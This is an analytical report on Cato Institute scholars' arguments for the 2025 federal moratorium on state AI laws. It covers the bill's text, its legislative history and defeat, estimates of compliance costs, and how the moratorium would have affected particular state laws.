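# The Cato Institute's support for the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

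## The proposed moratorium and the Cato scholars who wrote about it

In 2025 Congress considered a proposal to stop US states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at artificial intelligence. Jennifer Huddleston, who works on technology policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, backed the proposal. The House of Representatives passed it in May as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

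The proposal was a response to a surge of state legislation. In the first five months of 2025, lawmakers across the country introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills, the great majority of them in state legislatures, according to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Companies selling AI products nationwide faced the prospect of having to obey differing state rules all at once.

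The moratorium was a temporary ban that would have applied only to states and their cities and counties. Congress and federal agencies could still have made AI rules. The ban's legal force would have come from preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also explicitly forbid states to act on a subject. Lawyers call the second kind express preemption, and Frazier and Thierer classified the moratorium that way. Congress often preempts state rules to set a national rule of its own, but the moratorium would not have set one.

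### What Section 43201(c) barred

The proposed moratorium was Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. For ten years from enactment, it would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It covered only enforcement, so legislatures could still have passed AI laws, and existing ones such as Colorado's 2024 AI law would have stayed on the books.

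The committee's first wording, as quoted by Fortune (2025) in mid-May and later by Hung (2026), covered any state law "regulating" AI and did not mention commerce. By the time the House voted, the drafters had limited the ban to models and systems "entered into interstate commerce", meaning commerce across state borders. A product sold nationwide would easily have met that condition, so the change probably left most commercial AI covered.

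The definitions were broad too. An AI system meant any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. An automated decision system meant any computational process, whether derived from machine learning or plain statistical modelling, that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That description covers a conventional credit score, which few people would call AI.

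The section then listed what states could still enforce. One exception was simple: it spared any provision to the extent that breaking it carries a criminal penalty. The other exception had three conditions:

- The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement in a way that helps people adopt it.
- The law could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, data handling, documentation or civil liability. It could do so only if federal law imposed the requirement, or if a generally applicable law imposed it in the same way on non-AI systems that do comparable work.
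- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

A generally applicable law, such as one against fraud or discrimination, applies whether or not anyone uses AI. Supporters of the moratorium relied heavily on the clause that mentions such laws. Frazier and Thierer present the conditions as separate exceptions, so that a law meeting any one of them would be exempt, and they conclude that a general consumer protection statute could still apply to AI products. Huddleston (2025) cites their guide in support of the same point in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, a September filing to the Justice Department.

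The House text, however, joins the three conditions with "and". Read literally, a law had to meet all of them, and the primary purpose of a statute against hiring discrimination is not to facilitate AI. Such a statute might still have survived, because a court could hold that it does not regulate AI at all and so needs no exception. Frazier and Thierer mention a principle that would favour this reading, the presumption against preemption, under which judges should not take a federal law to override the states' traditional powers unless Congress clearly meant it to. They add that the principle's role in express preemption cases is debated. But the drafters included generally applicable laws in the conditions, which suggests that they thought the ban would otherwise catch some of them. General laws would probably have survived, but perhaps only after litigation, and with less support in the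 text than the supporters' summaries imply.

In *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, MultiState, a consulting firm that tracks state bills, sorts existing kinds of state law into two groups. The moratorium would likely have blocked laws that require disclaimers on political deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people), laws against unauthorised digital replicas, and laws on facial recognition. It would likely not have affected incentives for AI development, anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws, or consumer data privacy laws apart from their AI-specific provisions. MultiState also lists AI-specific criminal provisions on fraud among the blocked laws, but the House-passed text made an exception for criminal penalties that would have spared them.

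### From the House bill to the Senate vote

The moratorium's supporters put it in a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, but reconciliation, a special procedure for fiscal legislation, limits debate. Under the Byrd rule, however, senators can object to a provision as "extraneous" if it has no effect on the federal budget, or if its budget effect is merely incidental to some other aim. If the objection succeeds, keeping the provision takes 60 votes.

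Supporters of the ban on state AI laws defended it as a budget measure by pointing to the $500 million that Section 43201 also gave the Commerce Department to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. Frazier and Thierer recount that opponents such as the National Conference of State Legislatures replied that the ban's main effect was to limit state authority and that it had little to do with federal spending.

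According to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposed the measure, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text on 11 May 2025 and approved it on 14 May. The full House passed the bill on 22 May. Sullivan (2025), in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*, gives the margin as 215 to 214.

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Texas Republican Ted Cruz, then rewrote the provision in a text dated 5 June (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). It replaced the House's direct ban with a moratorium tied to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, through which the federal government pays states to extend internet service. The next day, Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, attacked the new version as a restriction on states' access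 to federal funds.

The House text would have made a state's AI rules unenforceable whatever the state did. Under the Senate text, those rules would have kept their legal force, and a state could have gone on enforcing them by giving up federal money. Congress would have been paying states to hold back, which strictly speaking is not preemption, and the pressure on each state would have depended on how much it wanted the grants. The amount of money at risk is less clear from contemporary reports. The Markup's *State AI Regulations Safe After Senate Strips Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) describes the condition as applying to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding for AI infrastructure and broadband. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators objected that the pause put popular internet grants at risk.

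Tying the moratorium to money also helped it satisfy the Byrd rule. In *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium*, the advocacy group Americans for Tax Reform praised the committee for "threading the budgetary needle" and reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, had allowed the moratorium to stay in the bill.

The moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, argued that the Senate text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws, including those on children's online safety and the use of people's images and likenesses.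 The compromise would have kept the link to broadband money, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The agreement collapsed on 30 June, when Blackburn backed out. She said in a statement that the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state protections before it had passed federal ones (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Sentinel Colorado reported that Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said President Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement". Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, and others in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment on 1 July at around 4:30 in the morning (EPIC, 2025, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*).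 Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

The moratorium had more support than the 99–1 vote suggests. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) records that Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, withdrew the compromise, urged colleagues to remove the provision, and voted for removal. After that, senators who liked the moratorium had little to gain by defending it. Because Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, the Senate never voted on the five-year version. The text it struck still set a ten-year moratorium, although some reports, including The Markup's, describe the moratorium as already cut to five years before its defeat. The rest of the bill became law on 4 July.

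### Cato and its authors

The Cato Institute (2026) dates its founding to 1977 and gives its principles as individual liberty, limited government, free markets and peace. Its scholars write under their own names. A notice at the end of its June 2025 paper on state AI regulation tells readers not to attribute the author's views to the institute or its directors, and not to take the paper as an attempt to help or hinder any bill before Congress. "Cato's support" for the moratorium is therefore shorthand for what particular people wrote, and in the summer of 2025 the record is short:

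- 10 June: Cato published Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, as its Policy Analysis no. 997. Joshua Levine urged state and local lawmakers to regulate AI sparingly, because of the useful products that their rules might prevent. Levine worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a separate think tank, and the paper takes no position on the moratorium.
- 12 June: Huddleston published "Preventing the Patchwork Promotes Innovation: Why a Moratorium on State AI Policy Makes Sense" on Cato's blog. As the title indicates, it endorses a moratorium as a way to head off conflicting state rules.
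- 25 June: Cato scheduled a public conversation between Matt Mittelsteadt, one of its research fellows in technology policy, and Representative Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican. The announcement, Cato Institute's *Fireside Chat* (2025), lists the ten-year moratorium among the topics, next to export controls on AI. It gives no opinion of Mittelsteadt's on the proposal, and an invitation to discuss a bill is no evidence of support for it.

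Huddleston's is the only one of the three that amounts to an endorsement. A lawyer by training, Huddleston is a senior fellow at Cato and studies how new technologies and government agencies affect each other, according to a biography from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation. In the September filing to the Justice Department, after the moratorium's defeat, Huddleston again argues that a pause would have given Congress time to debate AI policy without a costly patchwork of state laws forming in the meantime. Huddleston describes the measure there as a limit on the states' ability to pass disruptive laws. This is closer to the House's ban than to the Senate's funding condition, which the filing does not discuss, but even the House text barred states from enforcing such laws, not from passing them.

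Kevin Frazier, co-author of the R Street guide, defended the moratorium in summer 2025, but this was not Cato's work. In June 2025 Frazier was at the University of Texas School of Law and Lawfare, a legal publication where Frazier is a senior editor. The Cato Institute announced Frazier's appointment as an adjunct research fellow on 6 February 2026. The biography published with Lawfare's podcast about the moratorium's defeat lists the Cato position, so it is easy to count Frazier as a Cato voice by mistake.

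The idea came from the guide's other author, Adam Thierer of R Street, who proposed it in 2024 in a post on R Street's website. In testimony to Congress that June, Thierer (2024) called for a "learning period moratorium on burdensome new AI regulations". On 3 April 2025 he put the proposal to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer 2025). The committee released Section 43201(c) less than six weeks later. The timing suggests influence but does not prove it. That May, Thierer told a House subcommittee that a moratorium would give innovators "some breathing space" (quoted in R Street Institute, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). Unlike the 2024 formula, the House text would have suspended laws already in force as well as new ones.

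Thierer has ties to Cato as well. The institute published Thierer's book *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* in 2020, and Huddleston's September filing cites three pieces Thierer co-wrote, including one on the danger that California and other states pose to AI development.

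## The argument against fifty sets of state rules

Laid out as premises, the case that Huddleston made in June 2025 and restated in September runs as follows:

1. States are passing many AI laws.
2. Where the laws differ, a company selling nationwide has to pay to comply with each of them.
3. Small companies can least afford this.
4. AI products cross state borders, so one large state's rules end up governing people who live elsewhere.
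5. Congress should therefore hold the states back while it debates a national policy.

The argument can hold even if no individual state law is bad. A late-2025 Cato Institute post, apparently also by Huddleston, extends it to regulatory sandboxes, in which a state relaxes its rules for companies testing new products. If fifty states ran sandboxes and none recognised another's approvals, a company would have to apply fifty times.

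### Counting the laws

According to that post, states have considered over 1,000 AI bills "to date", and more than 160 have become law. Other totals differ widely, mostly because they include different things. In the spring of 2025, when Frazier and Thierer wrote of more than 1,000 bills, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) counted about 550. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives a full-year total of 1,208. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a Consumer Federation of America reply to the moratorium's supporters, uses a Vanderbilt University database and compares its total with a much narrower one from IAPP.

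| Count | Period | What it includes | Bills | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL | 2025, to mid-May | AI bills in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico | about 550 | not given |
| MultiState | All of 2025 | Anything AI-related, including study groups and budget items | 1,208 | 144 |
| Vanderbilt database, cited by Winters and Weiland | 2025, to 11 August | All state AI bills active that year | 1,065 | 219 |
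| IAPP tracker, cited by Winters and Weiland | 2025, to July | Only bills that apply generally to private organisations | 56 | 6 |

The relevant number for a company is how many enacted laws oblige it to do something. Of the 136 laws listed in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) as of November, only 26 place mandates on private developers of AI or on deployers, the businesses that use it. Another 65 deal with deepfakes, 19 govern only public agencies, and 26 contain no mandates. Most of the private-sector mandates are narrow. One California law, for example, requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human.

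The "over 1,000" figure reflects legislators' interest in AI much better than it reflects what companies have to obey. A count of laws can also understate the burden, since one broad statute may burden a company more than dozens of laws on deepfakes. The usual example is Colorado's 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* reports that no state passed a similarly broad law in 2025.

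By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills, more than in all of 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). But Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) reports that 29 states had enacted AI laws by the middle of the year, down from 39 at the same point in 2025.

### What differing laws cost

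Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives the example of a hiring tool. In California its maker must keep records for four years and test for bias. Colorado's law adds impact assessments, and New York City requires an independent bias audit and its own form of notice. Each jurisdiction defines the core terms differently, so the company has to analyse the same product three times.

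The article calls these frameworks "incompatible", but a company can comply with all of them by keeping the records, writing the assessment and paying for the audit. While the Senate was debating the moratorium, Kristin O'Donoghue of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (2025) that she knew of no clear case in which obeying one state's AI law made it impossible to obey another's. She conceded that the differences cost money. For instance, Colorado and Utah require different disclosures, so a company needs a separate process for each. Her argument therefore rebuts the claim that state laws contradict one another, but not the claim that complying with them is expensive.

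Sanders and Schneier (2025) write in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that the complaint about cost "rings hollow". They argue that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local regulation, and that the big AI companies already comply with European rules much more onerous than any state's. This argument is good for the largest companies but weak for a start-up without a legal department. Cars and drugs are also awkward examples, because federal agencies set the main safety standards for both.

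Huddleston wrote to the Justice Department that the current patchwork of state consumer privacy laws would cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032, and that the initial cost of complying with a single California privacy law could exceed $55 billion. These figures apply to AI laws only by analogy.

The trillion-dollar figure comes from *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, published in January 2022 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF scored each state by the number of privacy restrictions it had passed, plus a fraction of those passed by other states. It weighted the score by how heavily each industry relies on software, then compared the result with industry profits. Each additional point was associated with a 0.39 percent fall in profits. ITIF counted ten new restrictions in California's privacy law, which gives a 3.9 percent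 loss on profits of $1.19 trillion, or about $46 billion a year within the state.

ITIF then assumed that all fifty states would pass privacy laws over fifteen years, some strict and most lenient. In this scenario, the states' laws would cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. Huddleston attributes this sum to "the current patchwork", but only three states had comprehensive privacy laws when ITIF published its estimate. She counted a little over 19 in 2025, while ITIF's scenario reaches 32 within five years.

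As ITIF describes it, the score also doesn't account for overlap between states' rules. Ten similar-sized states with the same rule would add as much to the estimated cost as ten with different rules, even though the objection to a patchwork is that the rules differ.

The $55 billion figure comes from Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, a study for California's attorney general. They call it a "back of the envelope" cost. They assumed that three-quarters of California businesses would have to comply, and that each would initially spend between $50,000 and $2 million, depending on its size. They describe the total as an upper bound because the spending figures came from a survey of firms with more than 500 employees, and nearly 99 percent of California businesses are smaller. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the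 California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* argues that the true costs were higher.

ITIF cites the California estimate of $55 billion as support for its own estimate of $46 billion a year, treating both as annual costs. But Roland-Holst and colleagues estimated a one-time initial cost, so the similarity between the two figures is not evidence for ITIF's estimate. The California figure also measures the cost of complying with one demanding law, rather than the cost of a patchwork of state laws. A federal law with the same requirements would have cost California companies about as much.

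Some later estimates do concern AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected its package of rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits to cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) attributes $835 million of that to the rules on automated decisions, $207 million to risk assessments, and $2 billion to the cybersecurity audits, which have little to do with AI. For one business, the automated-decision rules meant 240 to 360 hours of programming, or roughly $22,000 to $33,000.

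Rinehart argues that official estimates like these are too low, partly because small firms have to hire outside specialists at higher rates. Using the state's numbers, he puts the ten-year cost of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. But the yearly amounts he quotes add up to only $2 billion to $3 billion, so his total looks about nine times too high. The regulator's ten-year estimate for the whole package was $9.7 billion. That estimate fell to $4.8 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), after the agency narrowed the rules in May 2025 without federal intervention.

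The largest AI figures come from the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) took a projection that Colorado's AI law would lower productivity in the state by 1 percent and applied it to the whole country. They estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. The law had not taken effect when they wrote, and Colorado legislators were still revising it in 2026, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026). The estimate also assumes that every state has Colorado's law, rather than a patchwork of different laws. If the projection is right, it is a reason to oppose that law at the federal level as well as in the states.

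The argument depends on how much more companies pay under differing state AI laws than they would under identical ones. None of these estimates isolates that extra cost. It is surely above zero, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### The burden on small firms

Compliance has fixed costs. A lawyer charges about the same to read a statute for a company of five people as for one of five thousand, so the fee takes a larger share of the small company's money. The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* cites figures from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, showing that a slight change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees and that a typical start-up has about $55,000 a month to run on.

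If ten states each require a separate change, the start-up pays $60,000, more than a month's resources. If seven of the ten have copied the same statute, one change satisfies all seven, so the company needs four changes and pays $24,000, or 44 percent of a month's resources. If one change satisfied all ten states, it would pay $6,000, or 11 percent. The cost depends less on the number of states than on the number of distinct requirements, and it takes ten of those to use up a month's resources.

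State privacy laws overlap considerably. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber, reports that most of the 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws have followed Virginia's model, with California and Maryland as stricter outliers. But editing a privacy policy is only a small part of compliance. Engine's *The newest attempt at a federal privacy framework* puts the full cost of each additional state at $15,000 to $60,000 or more. At that rate, ten states would cost a start-up roughly three to eleven months of resources. This range should already reflect some of the overlap, since it covers adding a state to an existing compliance programme. Engine's figures support the small-firm premise more strongly than R Street's do.

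Legislators also often exempt small companies. When ITIF wrote, California's privacy law covered a business only if it had more than $25 million in revenue, handled the data of more than 50,000 residents, or earned over half its revenue from selling personal data. O'Donoghue points out that New York limited its proposals on advanced AI to the largest models. Such thresholds protect most start-ups that build AI. They do less for small businesses that only use AI in hiring or lending, if the law applies to every employer or lender.

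### When one state's rules become national

Critics of state regulation often merge two separate worries. One is a patchwork of differing rules that a company must follow. The other is the Sacramento Effect, in which a company faces only California's rules because it builds a single product to satisfy them and sells it everywhere. Levine, in a paper for the Cato Institute, says the name plays on the "Brussels Effect", the spread of European Union rules to other countries. Levine adds that suppliers will tailor products to populous states, which crowds out the preferences of smaller ones.

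These two worries conflict, because the more companies adopt California's rules everywhere, the fewer separate sets of rules they have to follow and the less the patchwork costs them. The remaining objections are that California's rules are too strict and that people in Texas would live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, an essay in the libertarian magazine Reason, treats the two worries separately. It describes a patchwork as the "best-case scenario" and a costly California regime that only the largest companies can afford as the more realistic danger.

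Whether a state's rule spreads depends on whether companies can vary the product by state. ITIF reports that after Illinois passed a strict law on biometric data, Nest left facial recognition out of the smart home devices it sold there, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI pulled out of the state. Customers elsewhere kept the products. The Reason essay observes that a developer cannot so easily train one version of a large language model for California and another for Nevada. The Sacramento Effect is therefore most plausible for rules about how developers build and test models, and least plausible for rules about notices or optional features.

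The states have moved closer together on rules for the most advanced models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that runs to June 2026, finds the same core duties in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers must assess the risks of their models, take measures against them, and write and publish a safety framework. The details differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on severity. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside evaluation of models. A developer could probably satisfy all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty, including Illinois's outside evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's most demanding bill on AI models, S.B. 1047, in 2024.

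In a different rebuttal, Winters and Weiland find that 62 percent of the 219 AI bills signed in 2025 came from states that Trump won in 2024, and that California ranked only twelfth. This is a fair reply to the claim that Democratic states pass most of the laws, but it does not rebut the Sacramento Effect, which depends on the size of California's market.

### Levine's opportunity costs

Levine's paper is about the opportunity costs of regulation, which are invisible, unlike compliance bills. The opportunity cost of a choice is whatever one gives up by making it. For example, a company with a fixed research budget that funds one project forgoes another. Levine argues that in the short run, an AI rule takes money to administer and reduces output, and that in the long run, it prevents the development of products such as a drug or a warning system for natural disasters. Broader rules cause greater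 losses because they affect more uses of the technology, so he worries most about laws that regulate AI models themselves.

Levine's main evidence is a comparison with Europe, where regulators require companies to guard against foreseeable harms in advance. He notes that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology firms by market value are American and three are European. Venture capital investment in American start-ups in 2023 was 165 percent greater than in the EU. He calls Europe's regulatory approach "a key culprit". The comparison alone cannot show that, because the two economies also differ in capital markets, languages and much else. The EU's AI Act cannot explain the 2023 investment gap, since by CSIS's account the EU enacted it in June 2024.

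He gives two further reasons to doubt the states in particular. One is their limited capacity to carry out the laws they pass. Governments often lack technical staff, and a state that cannot judge an AI system may burden companies without protecting anyone. R Street cites the delays to Colorado's AI law as a case of a state regulating beyond its capacity. But the same shortage of expertise would hamper a state applying its general laws to AI, which the moratorium's supporters wanted states to do instead.

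The other reason is regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. Levine expects requirements for audits and impact assessments to lead to it. Large companies have the lawyers to meet such requirements and may welcome them as a barrier to smaller rivals. The theory is reasonable, and Levine cites the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which he says burdened start-ups and benefited incumbents. But O'Donoghue reports that large technology companies were advocating for the moratorium in 2025. If state AI laws mainly protected those companies from competition, one would expect them to defend the laws. Capture could also happen in Washington, where companies would have only one government to lobby.

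Unlike Huddleston's argument, Levine's is a case for light rules and does not by itself favour federal ones, because excessive regulation has an opportunity cost whether fifty legislatures write it or Congress does. Leaving AI unregulated also has an opportunity cost, in harms that a rule would have prevented and, as O'Donoghue argues, in adoption lost because the public does not trust the technology. Levine acknowledges that some regulation is worth having, but he does not try to estimate the opportunity cost of going without it.

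### From costs to a moratorium

If state laws do impose real costs, especially on small firms, those costs would justify several remedies about equally well. States could copy one another's definitions, exempt small companies, or accept an assessment written for another state. O'Donoghue suggests that they start with rules that have support on both sides, such as disclosure of safety practices and protection for whistleblowers. A moratorium is blunter because it suspends a law's benefits along with its costs.

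Huddleston prefers a pause because it would come before a costly patchwork had formed. Some officials with direct experience of state AI laws agreed. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, warned of a patchwork and endorsed the idea of a moratorium even though his state had passed the best-known AI law, according to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*.

The late-2025 Cato post refers back to two precedents its author cited in June, both from the early years of the internet. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet transactions, and Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Both laws prevented conflicting state rules. O'Donoghue replies that the tax act dealt with one narrow subject and initially lasted three years, whereas the moratorium would have covered an entire field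 for ten. Section 230 is even less comparable, because in it Congress set its own national rule on liability.

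## What Cato's scholars would leave to the states

Libertarians usually want power spread among many governments, so that people can leave a badly governed state and other states don't have to repeat its mistakes. Huddleston still wants Congress to limit state regulation of AI, because she thinks AI's development and use almost always cross state borders. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, a California rule on training models still affects people who leave California.

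The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Levine's Cato paper gives the example of an Iowa farmer selling corn to a Louisiana popcorn company. The late-2025 Cato post, apparently by Huddleston, describes AI as "almost always a matter of interstate, not intrastate, commerce" and therefore "an inherently federal issue".

Nearly all commercial AI is interstate, which shows that Congress may act, but not that the states can't. Levine writes that where no federal law exists, "states are free to regulate as they see fit". Insurers also sell across state lines, and the states are still their main regulators. To show that Congress should stop the states, Huddleston also needs the argument about the cost of a patchwork of state laws.

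### Where Huddleston draws the line

Between the September filing and the later post, Huddleston leaves four things to the states:

- how state governments buy and use AI, including its use by police
- safeguards for the data that state governments collect
- generally applicable laws, including updates that permit AI or make clear that using it does not excuse a wrongdoer
- energy policy, where she and her Cato colleague Travis Fisher see room for reforms that would also help AI companies

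Congress would be responsible for rules on model development, computing power and "other general aspects" of AI. Levine does not divide authority in the same way, but he names further areas where states already have a large say: land use, occupational licensing, and liability when someone misuses a model and causes harm.

Huddleston still supports a moratorium, though these reservations limit her support. In the filing, she says there is "certainly a role for states" and adds in the same sentence that the country must not stifle its innovators. In the post, she grants the states only a "potential role" and concludes that preemption will probably be part of the solution. She doesn't say in either piece that she would oppose a moratorium without her exceptions.

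It is also unclear whether a private business using AI on local people counts as intrastate use, because Huddleston's examples all involve governments. A Denver landlord who uses software to screen a Denver tenant, for instance, is acting within one state, but the software probably came from another.

### Four state laws

Supporters of the moratorium cited Colorado's 2024 AI Act more than any other law. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, a list of threatened laws from Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat.

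The act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed a narrower replacement, which the state senate had passed by 34 votes to 1. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new duties, which begin on 1 January 2027. Businesses that use software to help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or insurance must tell people they are using it. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

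The state was still drafting the detailed rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained that companies had only the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. A lawsuit by x.AI could also delay the January start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), but the date had not changed as of late November.

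Huddleston considers the subject of Colorado's 2024 act a federal matter. In her Cato Institute post, she treats the act as regulation of AI models and warns that a developer might withdraw a product from the whole country to avoid breaking one state's law. This description is incomplete, since the act also bound local employers and lenders that merely used AI. The moratorium was consistent with her view of the act, because the House text would have stopped Colorado from enforcing it. The replacement law covers software that uses personal data to help make decisions, whether or not the software is AI. The moratorium would probably have blocked that law too, because it protected automated decision systems as well as AI.

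California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, are a harder case. They cover hiring when software makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that an employer must notify applicants beforehand and either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works without discriminating unlawfully.

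Huddleston would probably leave rules on AI in hiring to Congress, even when an employer in Fresno turns down an applicant from Fresno. On one reading of the line she draws between state and federal matters, California could regulate that case because it is local. But the Cato post lists rules on AI in hiring among the state laws that endanger a light national approach, and she would rather rely on ordinary discrimination law. The moratorium would have blocked a California rule of this kind, so if this reading of Huddleston is right, her line and the moratorium's text lead to the same result here too. Frazier and Thierer discuss a similar case, in which a state adds a duty to its privacy law that applies only to companies using AI. They conclude that the privacy law would survive but the added duty might not.

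Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people against voice cloning. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024), gives everyone a property right in their voice and defines "voice" to include a simulation of it. A singer can sue someone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised imitation or knowingly distributes a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission.

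Huddleston does not discuss the act in the filing or the post. Holding the person who publishes a fake liable fits her category of updating old laws so that AI is no excuse, but liability for the toolmaker is closer to what she would leave to Congress, because the toolmaker could be anywhere.

Cantwell thought the moratorium could have preempted Tennessee's ELVIS Act because laws of this kind "specifically call out AI". But the act refers to an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" rather than to AI specifically, so a court might well have treated it as generally applicable. Unauthorised use is also a Class A misdemeanor as well as grounds for a lawsuit, according to a marked-up copy of the statute from Right of Publicity Roadmap (2024). The House-passed text spared provisions "to the extent that" breaking them carries a criminal penalty, so prosecutors could have kept enforcing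 the act. Whether singers could still have sued would have depended on how a court read the phrase "to the extent that".

The House text is therefore fairly close to Huddleston's position on voice cloning, though mainly because Tennessee had made the offence a crime. The Senate's June version dropped the exception for criminal penalties, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). This left Tennessee's act more exposed to preemption, which helps explain why the state's Senator Blackburn wanted the exemption for people's likenesses.

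Huddleston's line and the moratorium conflict over limits on police use of AI. She names law enforcement as a matter for the states. New Hampshire, for example, passed a law in 2024 that bars state agencies from using real-time biometric identification to watch public spaces without a warrant. Cantwell argues that the moratorium would have let states restrict AI they built themselves, but not commercial AI they bought. The text supports her, because a facial recognition system from an out-of-state vendor has "entered into interstate commerce" and the bill made no exception for a state's own use.

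The bill mentioned procurement only to protect rules that streamline it "in a manner that facilitates the adoption" of AI, according to the text in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). That could have protected a law that helped police buy facial recognition faster, but probably not one that required them to get a warrant before using it, or Maryland's ban on state agencies buying AI systems that lack adequate safeguards.

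Under the moratorium, a police chief could still have told officers not to use a product, and a state could have declined to buy it, because neither would have been enforcing a law against anyone. But a resident who sued to hold the police to New Hampshire's warrant rule would have been asking a court to enforce a state law that regulates AI. In the September filing, Huddleston calls for a "more balanced approach" that leaves police use to the states, but she does not mention that the moratorium she defends there would probably have taken that authority away. Another exception in the bill would have preserved it.

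### Whether general laws are enough

Huddleston would give states less power over AI than they want, partly because she thinks they already have the laws they need. According to the Cato Institute post, the problem in many of the cases people worry about is "the bad actor using the technology". A con artist who clones a grandson's voice to get money out of his grandmother commits fraud. An employer who screens out applicants by race breaks discrimination law, whether a manager or a program does the screening.

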